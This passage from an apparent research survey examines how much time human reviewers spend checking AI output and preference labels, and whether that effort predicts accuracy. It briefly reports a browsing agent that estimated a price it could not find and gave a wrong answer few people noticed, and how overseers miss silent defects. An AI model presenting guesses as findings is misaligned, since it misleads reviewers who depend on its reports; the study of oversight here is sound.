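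Grant rates jumped when examiners were promoted, then eventually fell as they spent more years at the same grade, which also doesn't look like a gradual decline in care. Among examiners at grade 14, the rate was more than five percentage points lower from the ninth year on than just after promotion. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners learn to build better rejections in the time they have, until the next promotion leaves them less time. They also checked characteristics that an examiner can't influence, such as whether the applicant was a large company, and these hardly changed as examiners rose through the grades.

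This is better evidence for a causal effect of effort than the correlations from peer review, although the Office controlled only the hours it allotted, not the hours examiners worked. It also shows that the three-hour limit in the BMJ study is not a general rule, since patent examiners spend 19 hours on an average application and still appear to make worse decisions when they have less time. In a report the Office commissioned in 2010, one examiner complained that there was "not enough time to do a proper job on a case".

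Whether rushed reviewers approve or reject too much depends on which decision they have to justify. An applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner can explain why not, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if all examiners had as many hours as those at grade 7, the Patent Office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. People supervising an AI agent could also approve too much if approving an action takes one click but objecting requires a reason. If they had to justify approvals instead, a shortage of time might lead them to reject too much.

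AI may shorten reviews even if nobody changes the official time allowance. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) applies the patent findings to human review of AI-generated work and argues that careful review is possible only if reviewers have enough hours to cover the number of items multiplied by the hours each one needs. If that workload grew by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers would postpone the shortage by only 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption, but Naito also cites a real surge in Japan, where the patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. If that volume persisted and the examiners' total hours stayed the same, each application would get 37 percent of its former time, a larger cut than an American examiner experiences between grade 7 and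 grade 14.

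## What does response time say about a preference label used to train AI?

A patent examiner who decides quickly has probably searched less, but a quick preference label is harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator sees two chatbot answers and clicks on A after eight seconds. She may have skimmed both and picked one to get to the next item, or A may have been so much better that eight seconds was enough. An organisation that treats time as a measure of effort would trust her label less. Researchers working on preference learning have recently instead treated a fast label as a sign of a strong preference and let the reward model learn more from it.

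In the drift-diffusion model, people answer quickly either when they need little evidence to decide (a low boundary, a) or when the evidence strongly favours one side (a high drift rate, v). For a preference label, v is how much more the evaluator values one answer than the other. The new methods estimate v from response times, and most assume that a is known or the same for everyone.

### From times to preference strength

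Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. In the drift-diffusion model, the mean choice over many judgments of the same pair is tanh(av), and the mean decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av). Dividing one by the other removes the hyperbolic tangent:

mean choice / mean decision time = v/a

An evaluator with a = 1 and preference strength v = 0.5 picks A 73 percent of the time. If choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as −1, her mean choice is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Dividing that by her mean decision time of 0.92 gives 0.5, the strength of her preference.

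Choices alone show the strength of a preference only through how often people pick each answer. This works badly for strong preferences, because nearly every label is the same. About 98 of 100 labels favour A at v = 2, and nearly all do at v = 3, so telling the two apart takes many labels. But the mean decision time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 at v = 2 to 0.33 at v = 3.

The last column below shows how many labels without response times are needed to match the precision of one label with a response time. It comes from applying formulas by Sawarni and colleagues to the simplest case, in which evaluators with a = 1 judge the same pair repeatedly.

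| Preference strength v | Share picking the preferred answer | Mean decision time | Labels needed without times, per label with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Response times add a great deal of information when preferences are strong, but little when they are weak. Sawarni and colleagues prove a general version of this for reward models that score an answer by adding up its weighted features. As the differences in reward grow, the variance of the estimates rises exponentially if the model learns from choices alone, but only linearly if it also uses response times. Li, Zhang and colleagues had already found that times help with strong preferences in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). They studied systems that decide which pair to show a person next, such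 as a shop that learns from how quickly a customer skips a product.

However, a high v/a can result from either a strong preference or haste. If the evaluator halves her boundary to 0.5 while v stays at 0.5, she picks A only 62 percent of the time. Her mean choice and mean time are both 0.24, so their ratio is 1, and she seems to prefer A twice as strongly as before. Repeated judgments could expose the mistake, since quick choices are less consistent when they come from haste than when they come from a strong preference. But evaluators in large RLHF projects typically see each comparison only once.

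Even repeated judgments would not reveal some careless habits. Someone who clicks at random has a mean choice near zero and appears to have no preference, which does limited damage. But someone who always clicks on the longer answer without reading is fast and perfectly consistent, and looks the same as someone who strongly prefers long answers. This matters because Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent labels in two RLHF datasets leaned in a particular direction, so they did not simply cancel out.

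Even a correct estimate of v measures how strongly people prefer an answer, not how good the answer is. If evaluators quickly choose a fluent answer that contains a false claim, a method based on response times will train the reward model to favor that answer even more strongly.

### When each pair has only one label

With one label per pair, nobody can calculate a mean time for that pair. A developer has to predict it from other pairs, and any error in the prediction carries over to the estimated strength. Sawarni and colleagues designed a correction for this. The developer first trains a rough reward model on the choices alone and estimates the expected time for each pair. The final model then minimises the average of

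(choice − (time − expected time) × rough strength − new strength × expected time)²

Suppose the true strength is 0.5, the rough model's estimate is 0.45, and the estimate of expected time is also 10 percent too low, at 0.83 instead of 0.92. Dividing the mean choice by this time gives 0.46/0.83, or about 0.56, which is 11 percent too high. Minimising the corrected expression gives 0.506, only 1 percent too high, because the two small errors are multiplied together, which makes a much smaller one.

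Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including an image-preference task, and it beat methods that used only choices. Text poses an additional problem because the time people need to take in the options may depend on what they have to read, whereas researchers often treat that time as constant for images. An evaluator may spend a minute reading two long answers and two seconds choosing between them.

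### When people disagree

Evaluators also differ in what they like, and most preference datasets don't identify who made each choice. Suppose three of four evaluators slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and the fourth strongly prefers B (v = −3). If a is 1 for all of them, they choose A 55 percent of the time on average, and a reward model trained on their choices will rank A first. But their average preference strength is −0.375, which favours B.

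*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah et al., 2026) proves that response times can recover this average even if every evaluator is anonymous and judges only once. The method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on how long it took, then averages the results. A developer may not want this average, because it lets one person with strong feelings outvote three with mild ones.

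The method depends heavily on how it interprets fast labels because it gives them much more weight than slow ones. With a boundary of 1, the formula gives a label a weight of 3.0 if it took 0.25 units of time, 1.0 if it took 0.5 units and 0.16 if it took a whole unit. The fastest of these labels counts about 19 times as much as the slowest. If people gave the fast labels carelessly, the least careful evaluators would have the most influence. The main proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious, but Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

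The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices, averaged the results, and then tried to recover the average from anonymous samples of choices. Without response times, the estimate's similarity to the average levelled off at just over 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match. With response times, it reached 0.998 in samples of 5,000 choices. The improvement was consistent, but choices alone already gave a close match.

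Sun and colleagues studied a related problem, where a model must infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. They prove that a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind language models, can fail at this however many choices it is given. This is because a choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. Adding response times solves the problem in theory, provided the times are averages over many people who share the same preferences.

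The real data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. The model was GPT-2, a small, old language model. The table shows how often it predicted the choices of people unlike those whose choices it had trained on.

| Examples from the new person | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% right | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In simulations, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of people from 69.4 to 87.5 percent, but lowered it slightly for familiar kinds, from 92.5 to 90.5 percent.

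People choosing between foods or sums of money have hardly anything to read, and only they can say which option is right. An evaluator comparing two explanations of a tax rule has to read both, and one of them may be wrong.

### ResponseRank and real annotation times

*ResponseRank* relies on a weaker assumption than these methods. It doesn't need a formula that links time to strength. It assumes only that, within a group of similar judgments, faster labels tend to express stronger preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues, who developed it, train a reward model in four steps:

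1. Group the comparisons so that times within a group are comparable, for example by putting each evaluator's labels in a separate group.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.
3. Add a dummy entry with a fixed score of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Adjust the reward model until the score differences it predicts make these rankings as probable as possible.

To illustrate the last step, suppose a group has one fast comparison and one slow one, and the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one in the fast comparison and 1 point above it in the slow one. The probability that the fast comparison ranks first is e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.67. The probability that the slow one then ranks ahead of the dummy entry is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or 0.73. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the two, 0.49. If the score differences were swapped,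 it would be 0.22, so training pushes the model to predict larger differences for faster labels. The dummy entry pushes the model to score chosen answers above rejected ones. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to standard reward model training.

In simulations with at most 50 training comparisons, *ResponseRank* matched the standard method's accuracy with 61 to 83 percent of the data. The simulated response times were based on the assumption that people respond faster when their preferences are strong. The gain was smallest when the times came from a drift-diffusion model. In that case, with all the data, accuracy rose from 76.3 percent with the standard method to 77.7 percent with *ResponseRank*. When the times contained no random noise, it rose from 77.7 to 82.1 percent.

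Misleading response times gave worse results than no times. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times at random, accuracy fell to between 67 and 69 percent, well below the standard method. Ranking everyone's labels together, without adjusting for differences in evaluators' speed, also gave worse results than ignoring time.

Kaufmann and colleagues then used real labels from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers. It has four labels for each of about 10,500 pairs and records the total time someone spent on each comparison. The researchers trained reward models with several signals of preference strength and scored them on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models.

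| Signal of preference strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (standard method) | 52.6 |
| Random rankings | 47.7 |
| Time spent | 47.2 |
| Evaluator said "clear" or "slight" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four evaluators | 55.6 |

Real response times worked no better than random numbers. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, the time-based model was more accurate than the standard one (72.4 percent against 70.9), but random rankings reached 72.2 percent, so the gain probably came from the ranking procedure. Agreement between evaluators was the most useful signal. With it, the model matched the standard method's final score using about 30 percent fewer pairs, but calculating agreement took four labels per pair, so this didn't reduce the number of labels needed.

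The response times may have failed to reflect preference strength because they included more than the choice. After choosing an answer, evaluators in MultiPref also rated its helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave reasons, all of which counted towards the total. Longer texts also took more time, with a typical correlation of 0.47 within one person's labels. Using agreement as a proxy for preference strength, the correlation with time was only −0.05 overall and −0.08 within one person's labels. Preference learning predicts a negative correlation, but −0.08 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation.

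Carelessness may also explain some fast responses. When *ResponseRank* ranked all annotators' response times together, it did worse than random rankings on new MultiPref comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that some annotators who were always fast may have given poor labels, which the method then treated as strong preferences.

### How evaluators read two answers

Recording what people read can help explain why they were fast or slow. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that evaluators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They recruited 300 people online to compare pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from a public dataset used to train helpful chatbots. Three people judged each pair.

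In 54 percent of cases, evaluators went back to a part of the text they had already left. They returned to the answer they eventually chose more often (38 percent of cases) than to the rejected answer (25 percent) or the prompt (26 percent). Of the evaluators who re-read anything, 74 percent read their chosen answer last, perhaps to make sure of it before clicking.

People also skipped more words in the answer they rejected, and the skipped words were mostly near the end. This supports the idea that some fast labels reflect an easy choice, since people have little reason to finish an answer that already contains serious mistakes. But it also means they could easily miss a mistake in the last paragraph of an otherwise good answer.

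De Langis and colleagues compared the reading behaviour of pairs of evaluators who chose the same answer with that of pairs who chose different ones.

| Reading behaviour | Where it was more common or higher |
|---|---|
| Re-reading | Among people who agreed |
| Going back and forth between the answers | Among people who disagreed |
| Time per word | Among people who disagreed (338 milliseconds against 315) |
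| Moves between the prompt and the answers | Among people who disagreed (2.56 against 2.42) |
| Share of words read | No clear difference (58% against 57%) |

Slower reading was associated with disagreement, which is consistent with people slowing down when neither answer is clearly better. But the difference was only 7 percent, far too small to judge a single label by. Re-reading and going back and forth both involve returning to an answer, but they had opposite associations with disagreement. Counting only the returns would therefore mix final checks with indecision.

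People who read more of the text did not agree more often either. A developer might therefore gain little by requiring evaluators to read a minimum share of the words, at least among those who already read a reasonable amount. The researchers had removed the 2 percent of cases in which someone read less than a tenth of the words, so the comparison doesn't cover people who read almost none of the text.

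All these results concern agreement, and three evaluators can agree on a wrong answer. Agreement was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, on a scale where 1 means people always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. The blurred text also changed the task, and some participants complained that it slowed them down.

### Choosing again three days later

People do not always prefer the same answer when they judge a pair twice. In a study described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68.0 percent of cases.

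These people were judging answers to their own questions, so nobody was better placed to know what they wanted. If we ignore ties and treat all pairs as equally hard, we would expect 68 percent agreement from someone who picks the answer she lastingly prefers 80 percent of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. About one label in five would then go against the evaluator's lasting preference. No effort signal could predict all of those labels, since some depend only on what came to mind that day.

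Stronger preferences seemed more stable. When participants had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) when they had called it "slightly better". The drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern for high and low values of v, but with so few cases the gap could be chance. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and used only the clear ones to train and test their reward model.

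Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer is a simple alternative to timing them. It takes one more click, and the reply doesn't depend on reading speed or text length. In MultiPref, using stated strength produced a better reward model than using time did, but the improvement over the standard method was too small to be statistically significant.

### Are fast labels more often correct?

Most developers couldn't check whether response time predicts label quality with the data they have. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models on preferences don't record response times. MultiPref has total times, but these include time spent on several other questions. Studies that compare response times with verified correctness in RLHF annotation are hard to find.

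The closest evidence comes from *Bias in the Loop*, which studied a different task, correcting labels suggested by AI. The time people spent on an item didn't predict whether they got it right. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). As in other labelling jobs, they got faster with practice, going from 71 seconds on the first three items to 48 on the rest.

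A direct test would use pairs of chatbot answers in which one contains a verifiable error. Researchers would record reading time separately from choosing time, and compare fast and slow labels by the same person on texts of similar length. If fast labels mostly reflect clear preferences, and evaluators can recognise the errors, fast labels should be right more often than slow ones. If fast labels mostly reflect random clicking, they should be right only about half the time. Including some pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and more fluent would also show how often people are both quick and mistaken.

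## Do people who spend longer checking AI output catch more errors?

Checking AI output is easier to study than preference labeling because researchers can plant an error and see who finds it. The few studies that also recorded time disagree about whether longer checks are better. People who spotted a hidden bug in an AI agent's code had spent almost twice as long on the task as people who missed it. But people checking a web-browsing agent's answers took about as long when they missed a mistake as when they caught one. Law students reviewing court files became faster and more accurate when an AI assistant pointed them to the relevant passages.

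### Bugs that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks and an AI coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote a function, which participants could read, run, edit or ask the agent about before handing it over. Two functions were correct, and two contained an error that made the supplied tests fail. The other two had a silent defect, meaning that the function broke one of the requirements but passed the tests. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

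Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The link between time and success remained strong after the researchers allowed for the round, the task's position in the session and each person doing several tasks.

This is direct evidence that time can predict error detection, but it probably overstates the benefit of checking for longer. The times cover the whole task, including repairs, which only people who had found a defect needed to make. Someone could have found the defect in five minutes and spent another five fixing it. Participants also set their own pace, so we don't know whether those who missed a defect would have found it with more time.

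People's confidence was a poor guide to whether their code was correct. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over code with a silent defect, they rated their confidence in it at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Participants rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they had taken longer than usual. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not clearly spend longer or run more checks than others. Finding a bug may also make people feel more thorough afterwards, which would inflate the link between ratings and detection even within one person.

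Most measures of activity, including typing speed and mouse movement, were about the same whether or not people fixed the defect. But people spent 62 percent of their time not typing when they fixed it, compared with 43 percent when they didn't. They may have been reading the code or thinking about the requirements. Software that subtracts idle time to get a cleaner measure of effort could remove this signal.

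### Checks that could find the error

One of the silent defects was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Repeatedly rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose it. Entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would expose it, because the balance should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues used this distinction to trace where each check went wrong. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond running the required tests. In 23 cases, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they looked into a specific risk, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. People fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they had this evidence, and in 2 of the 36 where they didn't. In five cases, people had the revealing output in front of them but didn't realise what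 it meant.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then did three more.

| Silent-defect tasks in which people... | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

People found and fixed nearly twice as many defects in the second round, although they were no more likely to check, so a record of whether they had checked would not have shown the improvement. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and the increase in revealing evidence was not statistically significant after allowing for differences between tasks.

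Advanced programmers also fixed more of the silent defects than beginners did (57 percent versus 17 percent), although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. How often people used AI agents made no clear difference.

Programmers had a similar problem judging assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten AI-written assertions each. The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

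One incorrect assertion was meant to test a function that returns the numbers two lists share, without duplicates. It seemed to match that description, but it rejected the right result whenever the first list contained a shared number twice. Trying [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] exposes the mistake, because the right result is [1] but the assertion requires [1, 1]. In follow-up interviews, developers often compared the parts of an assertion with the function's description instead of trying examples like this one, which may explain why they overlooked such mistakes.

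AI-written comments explaining the assertions did not improve the programmers' accuracy overall. Poor comments made the programmers more confident than no comments did (4.25 against 3.99), and the programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones.

People can also review a browsing agent's steps carefully and still miss a mistake. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people ask an agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

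A second study with 12 people compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. The figures below are for tasks where the agent's answer was wrong.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 294 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

The summary with the best result also took the longest to use, but people using the flowchart took over two minutes longer than those using the linked text and caught fewer errors. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gaps. Participants were also thinking aloud, which adds to the time.

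### Finding the evidence faster

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the agent's screenshots and text. Each of the 12 participants used both the new display and the original one. Overall accuracy was 72.9 percent with the original display and 77.1 percent with the new one. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

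| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Time when people missed an error | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with the new display, so the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. They spent 41 seconds less on the errors they caught, though this difference may not hold up in a larger sample. The display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the agent was mistaken, and the researchers suspect that these ticks made people more confident in wrong answers.

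People spent about as long on the errors they caught as on the errors they missed. With the old display, successful checks took 19 seconds longer than unsuccessful ones, and with the new display they took 4 seconds less. A timer that turned red after five minutes probably made the times more similar than they would be in ordinary work.

A larger experiment found that people can save time and become more accurate. Courts in Los Angeles review tens of thousands of debt-collection cases a year in which the company that bought the debt asks to win by default, usually because the debtor never responded. The reviewer has to check that the company's documents meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students to do this and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant.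 The assistant recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Trained annotators had already established the right answers by majority vote.

Students with the assistant took 12.8 seconds less per requirement, a saving of 25.9 percent, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher.

| Requirement | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Time saved |
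|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the claim came in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

Accuracy rose most on the first three requirements, where students had to search many pages for a specific fact. A quotation and a page link remove much of that search. In this experiment, the slower group was less accurate, so an organisation that used time spent as a sign of quality would have trusted the worse reviews.

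Only part of the gain came from better checking. Averaged over the study's seven requirements, unaided students were right 88 percent of the time, the assistant alone 93 percent, and students with the assistant 94 percent. Students could have achieved most of the improvement by accepting every recommendation. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. With a less accurate assistant, accepting wrong recommendations in this way could cancel the gain.

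The real court's reviewers have much less time, about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues found that 6 of 92 sampled cases had defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment, yet the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements the researchers audited. The unaided students caught 8 of the 11 such defects in their cases. Having more time may be one reason the students did better, but they also had a checklist and recent training, and they may have expected errors because they were in a study.

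### How much checking is worth the time

Nobody can check everything indefinitely, so a short check isn't necessarily a careless one. Lijo models the decision using the detection curve from search theory, in which k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Suppose a share q of an AI system's drafts contain an error. Each error costs R minutes to repair if the evaluator finds it and c minutes to sort out later if she doesn't. Her first minute of checking has a chance of about q/k of finding an error, and finding one saves c − R minutes. That minute pays for itself only if

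q > k/(c − R)

Suppose an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to sort out if it is missed. In minutes, k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85 percent. If a smaller share of drafts than that contains an error, checking takes more time than it saves.

If the error rate is above the threshold, she should keep checking until the chance that the draft contains an error she hasn't found drops to 0.85 percent. This takes k × ln(q/threshold) minutes.

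| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors that escape, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 8.5 |

An evaluator who follows this rule spends four times as long on drafts from the worst system as on drafts from the system with a 2 percent error rate, and misses the same number of errors in both. Her records for the two systems would show no link between time and missed errors, even though the extra checking was necessary. A better AI system saves her time but does not reduce missed errors until its error rate falls below the threshold.

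Making errors easier to find reduces the number that go undetected. If links to sources halved k to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.42 percent, and about half as many errors would be missed.

The rule depends on knowing the AI system's error rate, which is hard to establish when errors are rare. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.85 percent, an organisation would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters. With other detection curves, the best checking time follows a different formula, and the number of escaped errors is no longer constant.

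### When people trust the AI too much

An evaluator who underestimates the error rate will stop too early. Suppose 10 percent of drafts contain an error but she believes that only 1 percent do. With all else equal, she checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and errors escape in 8.5 percent of drafts instead of 0.85 percent. She saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs, but others spend more time than that sorting out the escaped errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

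Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it. If her estimate is ten times too high, she loses a net 7 minutes per draft to unnecessary checking.

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked short briefs containing nine financial figures for three companies, some with one wrong figure. To check a figure, it had to look up the relevant line in the company's accounts. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost.

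In one part of the test, Lijo fixed the number of lookups made by the reviewer, which was an AI system rather than a person. The reviewer caught none of the wrong figures with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. This measures the causal effect of effort, which studies of people checking AI output rarely do.

In another part, the reviewer chose how much to check. Twelve of the 40 briefs had a wrong figure, an error rate of 30 percent. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 percent, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per brief, out of a possible nine, and made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. It missed nine of the 12 wrong figures, so 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with an error.

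The reviewer followed its instructions sensibly. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error, and the reviewer had been told, falsely, that the rate was 3 percent. When Lijo added a warning to treat claims about the AI's track record as unverified, the reviewer still missed errors in 17.5 percent of briefs. In 26 of those 40 reviews, it called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

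The reviewer corrected a wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. Effort was therefore a much better predictor here than in the programming study, where people could run many tests without reaching the defect, or see the evidence and misread it. Time is likely to be most informative in work like checking figures, where each step covers a new item and gives a clear answer.

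People may not respond to a stated error rate as the AI reviewer did, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment that Lijo reanalyses. Business consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4, then a leading AI model, did it badly.

| Consultants | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
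| With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants who used GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment did no harm. The published data can't separate these explanations. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues gave the second reason, saying that the tasks felt low stakes and that more serious work would get more checking.

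### More output for the same reviewers

Trust can also grow because nothing has gone wrong recently. Participants in the programming study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its tests. When a task with correct code came between the failed task and the defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the drop is consistent with Anthropic's finding that testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session than early on.

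Workload may push people towards routine approval even if they don't trust the AI more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code that colleagues normally review before merging. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

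The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. Almost all the extra human review consisted of these approvals, as one would expect if people had no extra time for close reading, though an approval without comment can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. American patent examiners similarly approved more applications when they had fewer hours for each.

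AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than similar ones by the same author in the same month, and they attracted about 9 percent more comments. The extra comments may reflect more careful review, but the elapsed time includes waiting, and He and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to a shortage of reviewers.

The decline in human review did not visibly lower quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have caught many of the errors that people would otherwise have found. But these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that works but is hard to maintain. The company also did not record how long anyone spent reading, so the study can't show whether shorter reviews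 let more errors through. Chan and colleagues identify the same gap in AI research, where it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI systems.

Human attention per line of code seems to be falling elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub, which merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. Over time, reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the changes showed signs of AI use. Changes with signs of AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the data by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that it came from a few people who submit a lot of code.

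Companies can give some of the reviewing to AI, but that does not seem to have solved the workload problem for the people who remain responsible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed more than a thousand people who review code and tested whether those who used AI for reviewing had less difficulty with the volume of work. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes this difficulty. Interviews suggested that people may turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review.

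## Should judgments be weighted or filtered by effort?

Reviewers with too much to check will make some careless judgments. An organisation can weight some judgments more heavily than others, or filter out the ones it distrusts, which gives them a weight of zero. Either way, it needs to estimate how likely each judgment is to be right.

### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose several evaluators say whether a claim in an AI-written report is true, and true and false are equally likely beforehand. An evaluator whose accuracy is p says "true" about a share p of the true claims and a share 1 − p of the false ones. A "true" vote from her therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by p/(1 − p). If evaluators make their mistakes independently, each further vote multiplies the odds again. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

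ln(p/(1 − p))

and the side with the larger total wins. For every possible pattern of votes, this rule picks the more probable answer, so no other rule makes fewer errors on average. Nitzan and Paroush proved this in 1982, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, explain.

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
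| 99% | 4.60 |

An evaluator who is right 90 percent of the time (a weight of 2.20) outvotes two who are right 60 percent of the time (0.41 each). If both disagree with her, the odds are 4 to 1 that she is right. A simple majority vote among the three would be right 79 percent of the time, less often than she is alone. But six evaluators at 60 percent would outvote her if they all disagreed with her.

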